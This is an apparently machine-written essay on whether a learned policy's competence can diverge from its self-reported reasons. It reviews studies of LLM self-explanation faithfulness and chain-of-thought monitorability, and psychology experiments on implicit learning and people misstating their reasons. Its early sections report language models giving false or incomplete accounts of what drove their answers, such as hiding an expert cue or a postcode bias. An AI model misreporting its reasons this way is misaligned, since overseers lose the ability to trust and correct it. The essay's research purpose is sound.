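# Whether a learned policy's competence can diverge from its reports of its own reasons

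## The question, its terms and how a divergence is measured

Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, picked a particular wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 68 percentage points more often when one added sentence attributed that answer to an expert. When asked to explain its choice, the model mentioned the expert less than 2 percent of the time (Eftekharizadeh, 2026, *What Would Falsify It?*).

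Here a system's account of its behaviour did not match what it did. Psychologists documented similar mismatches in people long before language models existed. Philosophers have argued over a related question since Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. For trained systems, the question is to what extent such mismatches occur and what kind of test could detect them.

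A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions or outputs that a system learns in training. A driving model, for example, might map the last few seconds of camera images to a turn of the wheel, and a language model maps all the text so far to the next piece of text. A policy need not be written down, and a bank's lending rulebook is not a policy in this sense because it wasn't learned in training. *Competence* is how well the policy performs a task, measured on cases outside its training data because a system could score perfectly on familiar cases by storing the answers.

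A *report* is what the system says about how or why it acted. The *stated reason* is the factor or method that the report names. The *operative reason* is the factor or method that in fact produced the action, and we can test for it by changing that factor or method and seeing whether the action changes. A report is *faithful* when its stated reasons are the operative ones. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which means only that an explanation sounds reasonable to people. A faithful report can also describe a poor method of answering, as Qwen3-1.7B's report would have done if it had said that the model was going along with the expert.

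Divergence can take three forms, which one small task can illustrate. In an experiment from the forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, each question comes with two tables, one matching Greek letters to whole numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model must look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and name the colour that matches the result. Subtraction is not mentioned in the instructions, so the model has to learn it from examples. A trained model that names the right colours on new tables but gives no correct answer when asked for the rule shows *competence without report*. If it says it adds the two numbers, it has given a *false report*, an account that names a reason or method other than the one it used. A model that explains the subtraction correctly but then names the wrong colours shows *report without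 competence*.

These categories overlap a little. A model that gets the colours right and claims to add them is competent but lacks a correct account, and it has also given a false one. False reports are still worth naming separately, because anyone who relies on one will make wrong predictions, whereas someone who hears "I don't know" at least knows to look elsewhere. The definition covers false reports regardless of intent, including lies, guesses and habits of speech.

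### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which a series of layers transforms in turn. The strengths of the connections between the network's units are its weights, and training adjusts them. Nobody programs what each layer should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model, in which early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces because that reduced the model's errors. The last layer of a language model produces a probability for every token that could come next. One trip from the first layer to the last is a *single forward pass*. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

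Within a forward pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can return to earlier layers only through the text, when the model outputs a token and then takes it as input. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model must therefore write something down along the way. It can finish a shorter calculation without writing anything about it.

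Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with the output the developers want. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer.

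Models produce two kinds of text that look like reasons. A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer, and the answer can depend on it. A *post-hoc explanation* is text that a model writes after its answer, when someone asks for its reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

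The model had already written its choice of the sugar cube when it began defending it, so the defence cannot have influenced the choice. The defence came from further forward passes, which took the answer as part of their input. Those passes have access to values that the network computed while it was choosing, so the information behind the decision may well be available to them. But as Eftekharizadeh stresses, nothing guarantees that the explanation uses this information, and it could equally be a plausible story based on the question and the answer. A chain of thought has a better claim to be part of the decision process, because it serves as both working memory and report. Researchers can test this by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes. However, even a chain of thought that the model needs may leave out other things that affected the answer.

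### Why rewarding correct answers does not reward correct self-description

Much reinforcement learning for reasoning scores the final answer and nothing else. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) sets this out formally. Let τ be the whole text of one attempt, from the question to the last token the model writes, and let r(τ) be its reward. With questions drawn from a distribution D, training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward

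R(D, θ) = E[r(τ)],

and outcome-based training is the case where r(τ) depends on τ only through its final token. Take two attempts that both end in the correct answer, one by way of a true account of how the model got there and the other by way of nonsense. They share a final token, so they earn the same reward. It follows that two policies which give the same answers equally often to each question have the same R, whatever they write along the way.

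Training still shapes the chain of thought indirectly, because it reinforces text that helps the model reach right answers. But useful notes can be incomplete or private. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this respect to the numbers inside the network, which training also shapes only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. A post-hoc explanation lacks even this indirect pressure, since the reward depends on a token that came before it. One commenter on the forum post made the same point about its games, noting that a model gets no extra reward for writing "I know the rules".

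Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning do shape a model's explanations, but largely by making them resemble what people write. Most text about loan decisions mentions income, so a model trained on such text will tend to mention income when it explains a loan decision, whether or not income affected its decision. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) concludes more generally that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee any link between a model's explanation and the process behind its behaviour. Human raters can make explanations less accurate if they see them and prefer the ones that sound good.

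The obvious remedy is to train on correct explanations, but there is no ready-made set of them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model's decisions change under intervention. Researchers therefore cannot reuse labels from one model on another, or even on the same model later in training, and have to keep measuring. Several groups now do this, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train directly for chains of thought from which a reader can predict behaviour.

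This removes one reason for assuming that reports agree with policies, but it doesn't prove that they diverge. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect agreement. They argue that pre-training leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do, so by default a person can follow the chain of thought on problems too hard for the model to solve without one. Whether reports and policy agree in a given case has to be measured.

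### A worked example

In this invented example, a lender has trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. Testers give it 100 applications from outside its training data and ask for the reason for each decision, and the reason it outputs is always the applicant's income. They then resubmit each application twice, once changing only the income, by a third, and once changing only the postcode, to one in a different district. Changing the income flips 3 of the 100 decisions, and changing the postcode flips 61.

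The report is false as a general account of how the model decides. It names income, which made a difference in only 3 of the 100 cases at that size of change, and omits postcode, which made a difference in 61. Anyone relying on the report would have wrongly predicted that a new postcode changes nothing in those 61 cases. Chance in the choice of applications is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 9 percent for income and from 51 to 71 percent for postcode.

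The test still found no operative reason for the applications that flipped under neither change, which number between 36 and 39 depending on whether the 3 income cases are among the 61. A larger change in income might also have flipped more decisions. If the model rejects everyone below 15,000 a year and most applicants earn 40,000, a change of a third will almost never move an applicant across that threshold, even though income matters a great deal. Cutting every income to zero might flip the decisions of nearly any lender, so testers would learn little about these particular decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures both whether an edit flips the model's prediction and how close the edited input stays to the original. It also measures how much the edit overlaps with the evidence that human annotators marked.

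Language models often pick their tokens partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different days. If resubmitting the applications unaltered also flips 3 in 100 decisions, the income test has not detected an effect. The direction of the flips helps distinguish a preference from this noise. Suppose that in 58 of the 61 postcode cases the model approved the applicant from district A and rejected the same applicant from district B, and in the other 3 it did the reverse. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no outcomes, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (58 − 3)² / 61 ≈ 49.6, far above the 3.84 that marks significance at the 5 percent level. A split of 31 to 30 would give about 0.02, in which case the decisions would be unstable but show no sign of a consistent preference between the districts.

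Even a result of 58 to 3 doesn't show how the model uses the postcode. The model may use it as a proxy for house prices, or for how often earlier borrowers in the district defaulted. The edit may also have introduced another difference, such as a mismatch between the applicant's new address and an employer 300 miles away.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a real version of this design on loan applications and other tasks, using a second language model to discard edits that changed more than the intended factor. For pairs of applications where the decision flipped, they checked whether the model's reasoning cited the factor as a justification. They dropped factors cited in more than 30 percent of those pairs and applied McNemar's test to the flips for the rest. Merely repeating a factor from the application did not count as citing it, but dismissing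 it as "not a factor" did. A false denial that an applicant's religion affected the decision would therefore have counted as citing religion.

Counting flips does not show what happened inside the model while it wrote "income". The model may not have used the postcode at that stage, or the postcode may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh points out that the transcripts would look identical in both cases, so the absence of a cause from the explanation does not show that the model did not use it. Counting flips does not measure competence either. The lender would need repayment records to learn whether the decisions were any good, because a model that sorts people by postcode might predict repayment well or badly.

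When a model reports a method rather than a factor, the tester applies that method to the same cases and compares the results with what the model did, as *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* does with rules for classifying objects. The cases must be ones on which rival methods give different results. In the table task, the numbers 7 and 3 work because adding gives 10 and subtracting gives 4, but 7 and 0 would not, since both methods give 7. For a chain of thought, *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, describes changing the factors that the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

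### Two controls

If the invented result were reversed, so that income flipped 61 decisions and postcode flipped 3, the report would be broadly faithful. It would still be poor evidence that the model has any information about itself, because almost anyone would guess "income" as the reason for a loan decision. Two controls address this problem.

One control is the rate at which a model would name the right rule without any training on the task. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* shows how easily experimenters can miss it. In a variant of the table task where the hidden step was addition, the trained model stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. This looked like self-knowledge until the experimenters found that the model had guessed the rule about as often before training. In an invented example, if a trained model states the rule in 40 of 100 trials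 and the untrained one in 38, training accounts for at most 2 points, and the 40 alone is very little evidence of self-knowledge. An unusual rule makes the control easier to pass, since few models will guess subtraction when addition is the more natural idea.

The other control is how well an outside observer would explain the same behaviour. A different model, or a person, is shown the applications and the decisions and asked what the lender's model bases its decisions on. If the observer does as well as the lender's model, the model's report could rest on the same public evidence. If the model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of its own processes that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this comparison directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They train a copy of a model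 and a different model to predict, among other things, whether removing a hint from a question would change the original model's answer. The copy did better, though it had been close to useless without the extra training.

In such a comparison, an observer that is weak or has fewer examples to learn from will make the model's self-knowledge look more impressive than it is. A model that fails to beat a good observer may still have given an accurate report. For example, a lender's model could work out that it relies on postcodes by reading through its past decisions, as an auditor would, and describe that reliance correctly without any privileged access to it.

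## Experiments on people who learn a skill and are asked what they learned

Psychologists have run versions of the table task on people since the 1960s. They set a task with a hidden rule, let people practise, test them on new cases, and then ask what the rule was. In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term *implicit learning* after seeing people in such an experiment improve without being able to say what they had learned. Since then psychologists have mainly disputed whether the learners lacked the knowledge or the experimenters asked for it in the wrong way.

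### Letter strings, lights and a sugar factory

Reber used strings of letters generated by an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. A grammar that he and others used in several later experiments has five letters, M, R, T, V and X. It allows MTTVRX and VXVT but not MVRTR. *Implicit Learning in Production* (Bovolenta and Williams, 2022) describes the 1967 study, in which one group memorised rule-based strings and another memorised the same letters in random order. After the first two sets, the group with the rule-based strings had better recall. After some learners had memorised grammatical strings, Reber told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They got about 79 percent right, where guessing would give 50, but they couldn't state the rules. In a 1989 review, he concluded that people unconsciously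 abstract the structure of a grammar from examples.

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer (1987) used a task with almost no verbal content. A light comes on in one of four positions, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. For some participants, the positions follow a sequence of ten that repeats without a break. These people sped up, and Frensch and Miner (1994) note that they slowed down again when random positions replaced the sequence, so they had learned something about the sequence and had not just become quicker at pressing keys. Their awareness of it is harder to judge. Of 12 people who practised the sequence with no other task, 11 said they had noticed a repeating pattern. But people can notice a pattern without being able to state it, and Frensch and Miner report that people who had learned the sequence did not necessarily know what it was when they had to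 predict the next position.

A third design asks people to control a system. In Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent's simulated sugar factory, the participant sets the size of the workforce on each turn and sees how much sugar the factory makes. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, both running from 1 to 12, the output at turn t is

P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1),

with results outside the range moved to its nearest end. On two-thirds of turns the program also shifts the output one step up or down. The target is 9,000 tons. If the factory last made 5,000 tons, hiring 700 workers gives 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, which is on target. Hiring the same 700 workers again gives only 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. The right workforce therefore depends on the last output, and this makes the rule hard to spot.

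Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice improved people's control of simulated systems but not their answers to written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved the answers but not the control. So people could get better at a task without getting better at answering questions about it, or nearly the reverse, depending on how they learned. Instruction improved control as well when people also talked through what they were doing, although talking alone affected neither measure.

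Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the factory best tended to answer the questions worst. Some researchers took this to mean that two learning processes compete, so that getting better at the task makes a person worse at describing it. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offer a simpler explanation, which is that good controllers do badly on the questionnaire because they have seen fewer of the situations on it. Participants had to predict the factory's next output from its current output and a new workforce, such as 6,000 tons and 900 workers. Someone who keeps output near 9,000 tons rarely sees that situation, while someone whose output swings widely may have seen it several times.

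Their two experiments supported this account but also showed its limits. People who controlled the factory better had met fewer distinct combinations of output and workforce, and people who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly. The account covers learners at an intermediate level, because a beginner who has learned nothing should do badly on both tasks and someone who works out the equation should do well on both.

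The scores in Buchner and colleagues' first experiment, with 38 students in Bonn, also show how modest this competence can be. In their second block of 30 turns, the students were on target about 9 times, counting outputs from 8,000 to 10,000 tons. Picking workforces at random would put the factory on target just under 4 times in 30. The students also did a little better than guessing on the two sets of six questions about the factory, averaging 2.39 and 2.61 correct, where guessing would average at most 1.5.

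### Patients who do not remember practising

People with amnesia show a wider gap between what they can do and what they can report. Brenda Milner's patient H.M. lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. In 1962 Milner reported that H.M. had learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) then taught amnesic patients to read mirror-reversed words. The patients improved at a normal rate and kept the skill for months, although many didn't remember the training sessions. Cohen and Squire described this contrast using Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

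Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Squire (1992) gave amnesic patients Reber's task. The patients classified new letter strings about as well as healthy people did but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Nissen and Bullemer had found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows long-term alcohol misuse, became faster at responding to the repeating sequence of lights without noticing that it repeated.

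These results are strong evidence that a person can acquire a skill without being able to remember the practice, but weaker evidence about whether people can report the method they use. H.M. was wrong about his past when he said he had never seen the star before, but he might still have been able to describe accurately how he moved his hand. Most people can't remember learning to add either, yet they can explain how to do it. The Korsakoff patients come closer to showing competence without the ability to report the method, because they failed to notice the regularity itself.

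Damage to a single memory system could produce the pattern that Knowlton and colleagues found in patients with amnesia, so the pattern does not prove that the brain has separate systems for skills and facts. Annette Kinder and David Shanks (2001) trained a small artificial neural network on letter strings and imitated amnesia by lowering its learning rate. With the lower rate, the network lost much of its ability to recognise old strings but little of its ability to classify new ones. Recognising a particular string requires a precise trace of it, whereas classifying a new one can draw on faint traces of many similar strings.

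### Letter pairs instead of a grammar

The dispute over Reber's experiments was about what his learners had learned. Reber tested whether they could state the grammar. But learners who used some other method would have had no reason to know the grammar, and their failure to state it would not show whether they knew the method they did use.

In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) proposed that people mostly learn which pairs of letters occur. Someone who has seen MTTVRX and VXVT many times can reject MVRTR without any idea of the grammar as a whole, because the pair RT never appeared. They tested this in three experiments with 264 psychology students.

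In the first experiment, 59 students studied the usual 20 strings. Another 30 studied only the pairs of letters that make up those strings, in matching proportions, so they had no way to reconstruct the grammar. Both groups then judged whether the same test strings were grammatical. The students who had studied whole strings did better overall, but some of the ungrammatical test strings began with a letter that the grammar never puts first, which nobody could learn from isolated pairs. With those strings removed, the students who had studied whole strings got 59.3 percent right and those who had studied pairs got 61.0 percent, a difference well within chance.

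The first experiment showed that pairs are enough to reach the usual level of performance, but not that people who study whole strings rely on them. The second experiment, with 117 students, came closer to testing the operative reason because it changed the pairs and measured the effect on judgments. Some ungrammatical strings contained a pair that never occurs in the grammar. Others contained only legal pairs, but with one in the wrong place, such as VRX, where the legal pair VR can't begin a string. Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student as the percentage of ungrammatical strings rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings rejected, so that guessing gives zero. Students averaged 19.6 on strings with an illegal pair and 7.0 on strings with a misplaced legal one. Control groups that had studied random strings scored around zero on both.

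So knowledge of pairs explained most of the students' performance, but their score of 7.0 for misplaced pairs was still reliably above the controls, so they must also have learned something about position. Much of that knowledge seems to have concerned how strings begin. The score was 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came elsewhere, although Perruchet and Pacteau caution that the pair's position was confounded with other differences between the strings.

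In the third experiment, 58 new students studied the strings and then rated all 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale from certainly absent to certainly present. They rated pairs they had seen at about 4.4 and the rest at about 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated each student's judgements by rejecting any string that contained a pair the student hadn't recognised. On the standard test, the simulated students scored 18.9 and the real students in the first experiment scored 17.2. This fit depends partly on the cutoff between recognised and unrecognised pairs, which Perruchet and Pacteau moved for students whose simulated rejections were too few. Even so, the students could recognise enough pairs to account for the usual performance.

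Perruchet and Pacteau point out that learners in two of Reber's studies from the 1970s often mentioned pairs of letters when they described what they knew. Anyone who scores such an answer against the full grammar will mark it wrong, even though it may be a fair account of how the learner made the judgments.

Reber's answer was that knowledge of pairs itself reflected the deeper grammar. He relied on a 1977 study in which he and Selma Lewis had people solve anagrams to make grammatical strings. The frequency of each pair in the solutions had a correlation of only 0.04 with its frequency in the strings people had studied, but 0.72 with its frequency in all the strings the grammar can generate. This seems to show that people had learned the grammar behind the examples, but Perruchet and Pacteau doubt it because of the choice of materials. Pair frequencies varied about nine times less in the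 studied strings than in the full set, which makes a high correlation hard to get. The anagrams also came from the grammatical strings that people had *not* studied, so they were rich in exactly the letters that were rare in the studied ones, and people can only build pairs from the letters they are given.

### What a test of awareness has to do

David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994) turned objections of this kind into two requirements. The *information criterion* requires a test of awareness to cover the information that produced the performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires it to detect that information as readily as the performance test does. They reviewed the literature and concluded that no study had convincingly met both criteria and still found learning without awareness.

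Asking people for the rules of Reber's grammar fails the first requirement if they relied on letter pairs instead. The sugar-factory questionnaire may fail it too, because it asked about situations that good controllers hadn't met. An open question at the end of a session tends to fail the second requirement. People may forget what they noticed, think a half-remembered pair isn't worth mentioning, or keep quiet because they aren't sure, but that knowledge can still influence a forced choice between yes and no.

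The choice of test largely explains why researchers disagreed about whether people are conscious of what they have learned. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* observes that researchers who thought some knowledge was inaccessible to consciousness, such as Reber, typically relied on verbal reports that resemble recall. Their critics used tests that resemble recognition.

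In a recognition test, however, a student could mark the pair VX as familiar because of a vague feeling that comes from the same learning the test is supposed to check for awareness. Paul Reber (2013), who is not the Reber of the letter strings, warns that defining implicit learning by awareness requires a precise definition of consciousness, and that the brain's memory systems often work in parallel on the same experience. If one system does the task while another stores reportable memories of it, a test can find awareness that played no part in the performance. A more sensitive awareness test is therefore also easier to pass because of a vague feeling, or a memory that the student didn't use in the task.

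Perruchet and Pacteau's students showed awareness of pairs by ticking boxes next to them, which is different from giving a report in the sense of the previous section. A faithful report of the proposed method would have to include "I reject strings that contain a pair I haven't seen", and the students did not say this. Their results undermine the claim that learners had unconscious knowledge of a grammar, but don't show how many learners could have correctly described what they did without being given a list of possible ingredients.

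### Small samples and unlucky selections

The evidence that people are unaware of what they learned is usually that they do no better than chance on a test of awareness. A small study can easily produce that result even if people have some awareness. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) examined this problem in studies of *contextual cueing*, in which people search cluttered displays for a target and get faster on displays that recur, apparently without recognising them. About a fifth of the awareness tests in the studies they collected gave a significant result, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. Pooling the results gave an average effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations above chance.

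If the true effect is 0.31 standard deviations, only about one in five studies with 16 participants will detect it using a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The other four will report that their participants were unaware, so a literature made up of such studies can mislead. Detecting the effect four times in five would take about 84 participants.

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by testing everyone's awareness and then analysing only the people who score at chance. Shanks (2017) showed that regression to the mean undermines this method. In an invented example, a group averages 58 percent on an awareness test where chance is 50 percent, and 40 percent of the variation between people's scores comes from real differences in knowledge and the rest from noise. The best estimate of the true score of someone who got exactly 50 percent is then 58 − 0.4 × 8 = 54.8 percent.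 On average, the people selected as unaware do know something, but noise lowered their scores. If they then perform above chance on the main task, the researcher will wrongly take this as evidence of unconscious learning.

This means that a chance-level score in a small sample doesn't prove that people were unaware of what they had learned. It doesn't show that everyone in these experiments was aware, either. An average effect of 0.3 standard deviations is small, and it could come from a few people who knew a lot or from slight knowledge across the whole group.

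### Better evidence that learners know more than they can say

Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) measured how much of a skill learners can put into words. While practicing with an artificial grammar, learners stopped at intervals to give instructions for an unseen partner who would do the same task. Other people who tried the task using only those instructions did better than chance but worse than the learners themselves. William Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) used the same method with the sugar factory task and found that learners' own control improved well before their instructions helped anyone else.

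This method handles the information criterion well because the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance what the learner knows. Anything the learner can say, in any form, counts if it helps the partner. But the gap between learner and partner is only an upper estimate of what the learner couldn't say, because partners may misread good instructions or be unable to apply in a few seconds what the learner had practised for hours. Berry and Broadbent found that verbal instruction alone had no effect on control, which suggests that the second problem matters a good deal. A fairer comparison would give partners practice at applying instructions known to be correct, and measure how far short they still fall.

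Zoltán Dienes and his collaborators asked learners how confident they were in each judgment and used the answers in two tests. The first test covers only the judgments that a person called pure guesses. If these are right more often than chance, the person has knowledge without knowing it. The second checks whether people are more often right when they are more confident. If confidence bears no relation to accuracy, they can't tell when they know something. In some experiments, learners of artificial grammars have shown unconscious knowledge on both tests. But a cautious person may call anything short of near-certainty a guess, so someone who does this when 55 percent sure will wrongly appear unaware.

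Dienes and Scott (2005) distinguished knowing that a string is grammatical from knowing why it is. Native speakers often have only the first kind of knowledge. They can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks. To separate the two, Dienes and Scott asked people whether each answer came from a guess, an intuition, a rule or a memory. People can be confident and correct in answers they attribute to intuition without having any account of how they reached them, so confidence alone can't reveal whether a person could report the method. For the present question, a person shows competence without report when they judge correctly but don't know why.

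More recent experiments have extended the search to speech. Bovolenta and Williams taught people English sentences containing four invented prepositions. For a given learner, *wa* might go with enclosed places and *gi* with open ones, following a distinction in Czech, while *ro* and *ne* appeared with both kinds at random. Learners then saw pictures and tried to recall the sentence that went with each, but some items were new and had no sentence to recall. Learners who could not state the rule when asked still used it to produce these new sentences. They believed they were remembering, so their account of where the preposition came from was mistaken as well as incomplete.

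That study measured awareness by verbal report, which Shanks and St. John distrust, so some learners may have had a partial hunch that they never mentioned. The wider literature is also divided. Bovolenta and Williams cite several studies in which people who reported no awareness had learned a link between invented determiners and whether a noun refers to something alive, and others that found no such effect. In an earlier study of Russian gender endings (Denhovska and Serratrice, 2017), unaware learners could judge sentences but failed to produce the right forms in writing. Accuracy in this kind of forced-choice test is typically around 60 percent, which makes it hard to tell a real effect from a spurious one.

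### Separating controlled from automatic use

Most tests probably draw on both aware and unaware knowledge, but every method so far treats a test as a measure of only one. Larry Jacoby (1991) devised the *process-dissociation procedure* to separate the two within one task. It assumes that people can choose whether to use knowledge they are aware of, but that other knowledge affects them whether they want it to or not.

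In a version for sequence learning, people practise the repeating lights and then generate a sequence of their own. Under the *inclusion* instruction they try to reproduce what they practised. Under the *exclusion* instruction they try to avoid it. Let I and E be the proportions of responses that match the practised sequence under each instruction, C the probability that a person has controlled knowledge of the next position, and A the probability that automatic knowledge would produce it. Under inclusion, a match comes about through control or, where control fails, through automatic influence:

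I = C + A(1 − C).

Under exclusion, a person with controlled knowledge uses it to avoid the practised position, so a match occurs only when control fails and automatic influence takes over:

E = A(1 − C).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = I − E, and rearranging the second gives A = E / (1 − C). If people match the sequence on 60 percent of inclusion responses and 30 percent of exclusion responses, then C = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and A = 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

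The term A(1 − C) assumes that automatic and controlled knowledge are independent, meaning that a person who has one is no more or less likely to have the other. The exclusion score measures only how often automatic knowledge acts without control, here 30 percent of the time, and not how often it is present alongside control. If the two never occur together, A is 0.30. If every piece of controlled knowledge has an automatic counterpart, A is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The data fit any value from 0.30 to 0.60, and the estimate of 0.43 comes from assuming independence.

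Critics, among them Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman (1995), argued that the assumption often fails because some people learn more easily than others and some items are easier to learn. Suppose half the participants are quick learners with C = 0.6 and A = 0.8, and the other half are slow learners with C = 0 and A = 0.2. Even if control and automatic influence are independent within each person, the group as a whole has I = 0.56 and E = 0.26, which gives an estimate for A of 0.26 / 0.70 ≈ 0.37, although the true average is 0.50. Estimating A separately for each person would fix the estimate in this example, but differences between items can cause the same error within one person.

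Guessing also complicates the estimates. With four positions and no immediate repeats, someone who knows nothing will match the practised sequence a third of the time under either instruction, which gives C = 0 and A = 0.33. An estimate of 0.43 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. A simpler comparison does not depend on the equations. If people try to avoid the sequence and still produce it more often than chance, they lack control over at least part of what they learned. Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans (2001) found this among people who had practised with no pause between one light and the next. In similar experiments, Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks (2004) found that people could avoid the sequence when told to.

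### Two kinds of learner in one experiment

People given the same task may learn it in different ways, which would help explain why such results conflict. Moreton and Pertsova (2024), in *Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning*, tested this with patterns of speech sounds in five internet experiments with 671 participants. In the first, people learned which invented words belonged to a particular grammatical gender, which depended on a single feature of the word's sound or of an accompanying picture. Some participants were given only examples that fitted the pattern, which should favour implicit learning. Others chose between a fitting and a non-fitting word and were told each time whether they were right, which should favour explicit learning.

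Moreton and Pertsova compared how people's performance changed as they learned with what they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards. On their account, explicit learners test one rule after another, so their accuracy should jump when they find the right one, and they should be able to state it. Implicit learners gradually adjust the weights on many small cues, so they should improve slowly and have no rule to state. This account of implicit learning is close to how training adjusts a neural network.

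Both kinds of learner appeared in every condition of all five experiments, and the objective signs of each kind of learning correlated with what participants said about how they had learned. Some participants discovered phonetic features on their own and made up names for them. In this task, then, participants' reports were informative about how they had learned, including when they said they hadn't been looking for a rule.

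The result also makes group averages harder to interpret. Suppose half of a group has found the rule and scores 95 percent, while the other half has learned nothing and scores 50. The group average is about 73 percent, and only half the members can state the rule. An experimenter who saw only these two figures might conclude that the members know more than they can say, although none of them do. Moreton and Pertsova complain that earlier studies of speech patterns rarely separated implicit learners from people who had searched for a rule and failed to find one. Neither can state the rule afterwards, but only the implicit learners have any competence to explain.

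## Experiments and case reports on people who misstate their reasons

Most of Reber's learners could not give a rule at all. People who have just made an everyday choice can usually explain it readily, and often confidently, so the question in their case is whether the reasons they give are the ones that led to the choice.

### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

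Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, while trying to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. They concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

It is also unclear how position affected the choice. It may have made the last pair look slightly sheerer. If so, a shopper who said "this pair is sheerer" correctly reported the impression behind the choice, without knowing what caused the impression. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics mistakenly expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper target is the process itself. Even so, the shopper's report would leave out position, which was an operative reason.

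In an older experiment by Norman Maier (1931), people credited the wrong cause even though they had seen the right one. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor instead described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, before he set the cord moving. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

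An individual's stated reason is harder to disprove when the hidden cause has a smaller effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then asked them to name things such as a detergent, for which the target answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Many of them may have been right. If 20 in 100 students name Tide after the cue and 10 would have named it anyway, the cue made no difference to half of those who gave that answer, but the experiment can't show which students those were.

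People also named causes that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86 percent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

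### The comparison with observers

These errors show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but they don't show how people arrive at their reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people judge which causes seem plausible, using general theories of why people do things, rather than looking inward and misreading what they find. Such reports would often be right, since many of these theories are true, so counting correct reports can't establish which account is right. To test for privileged access, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with those of observers who knew only a description of the situation.

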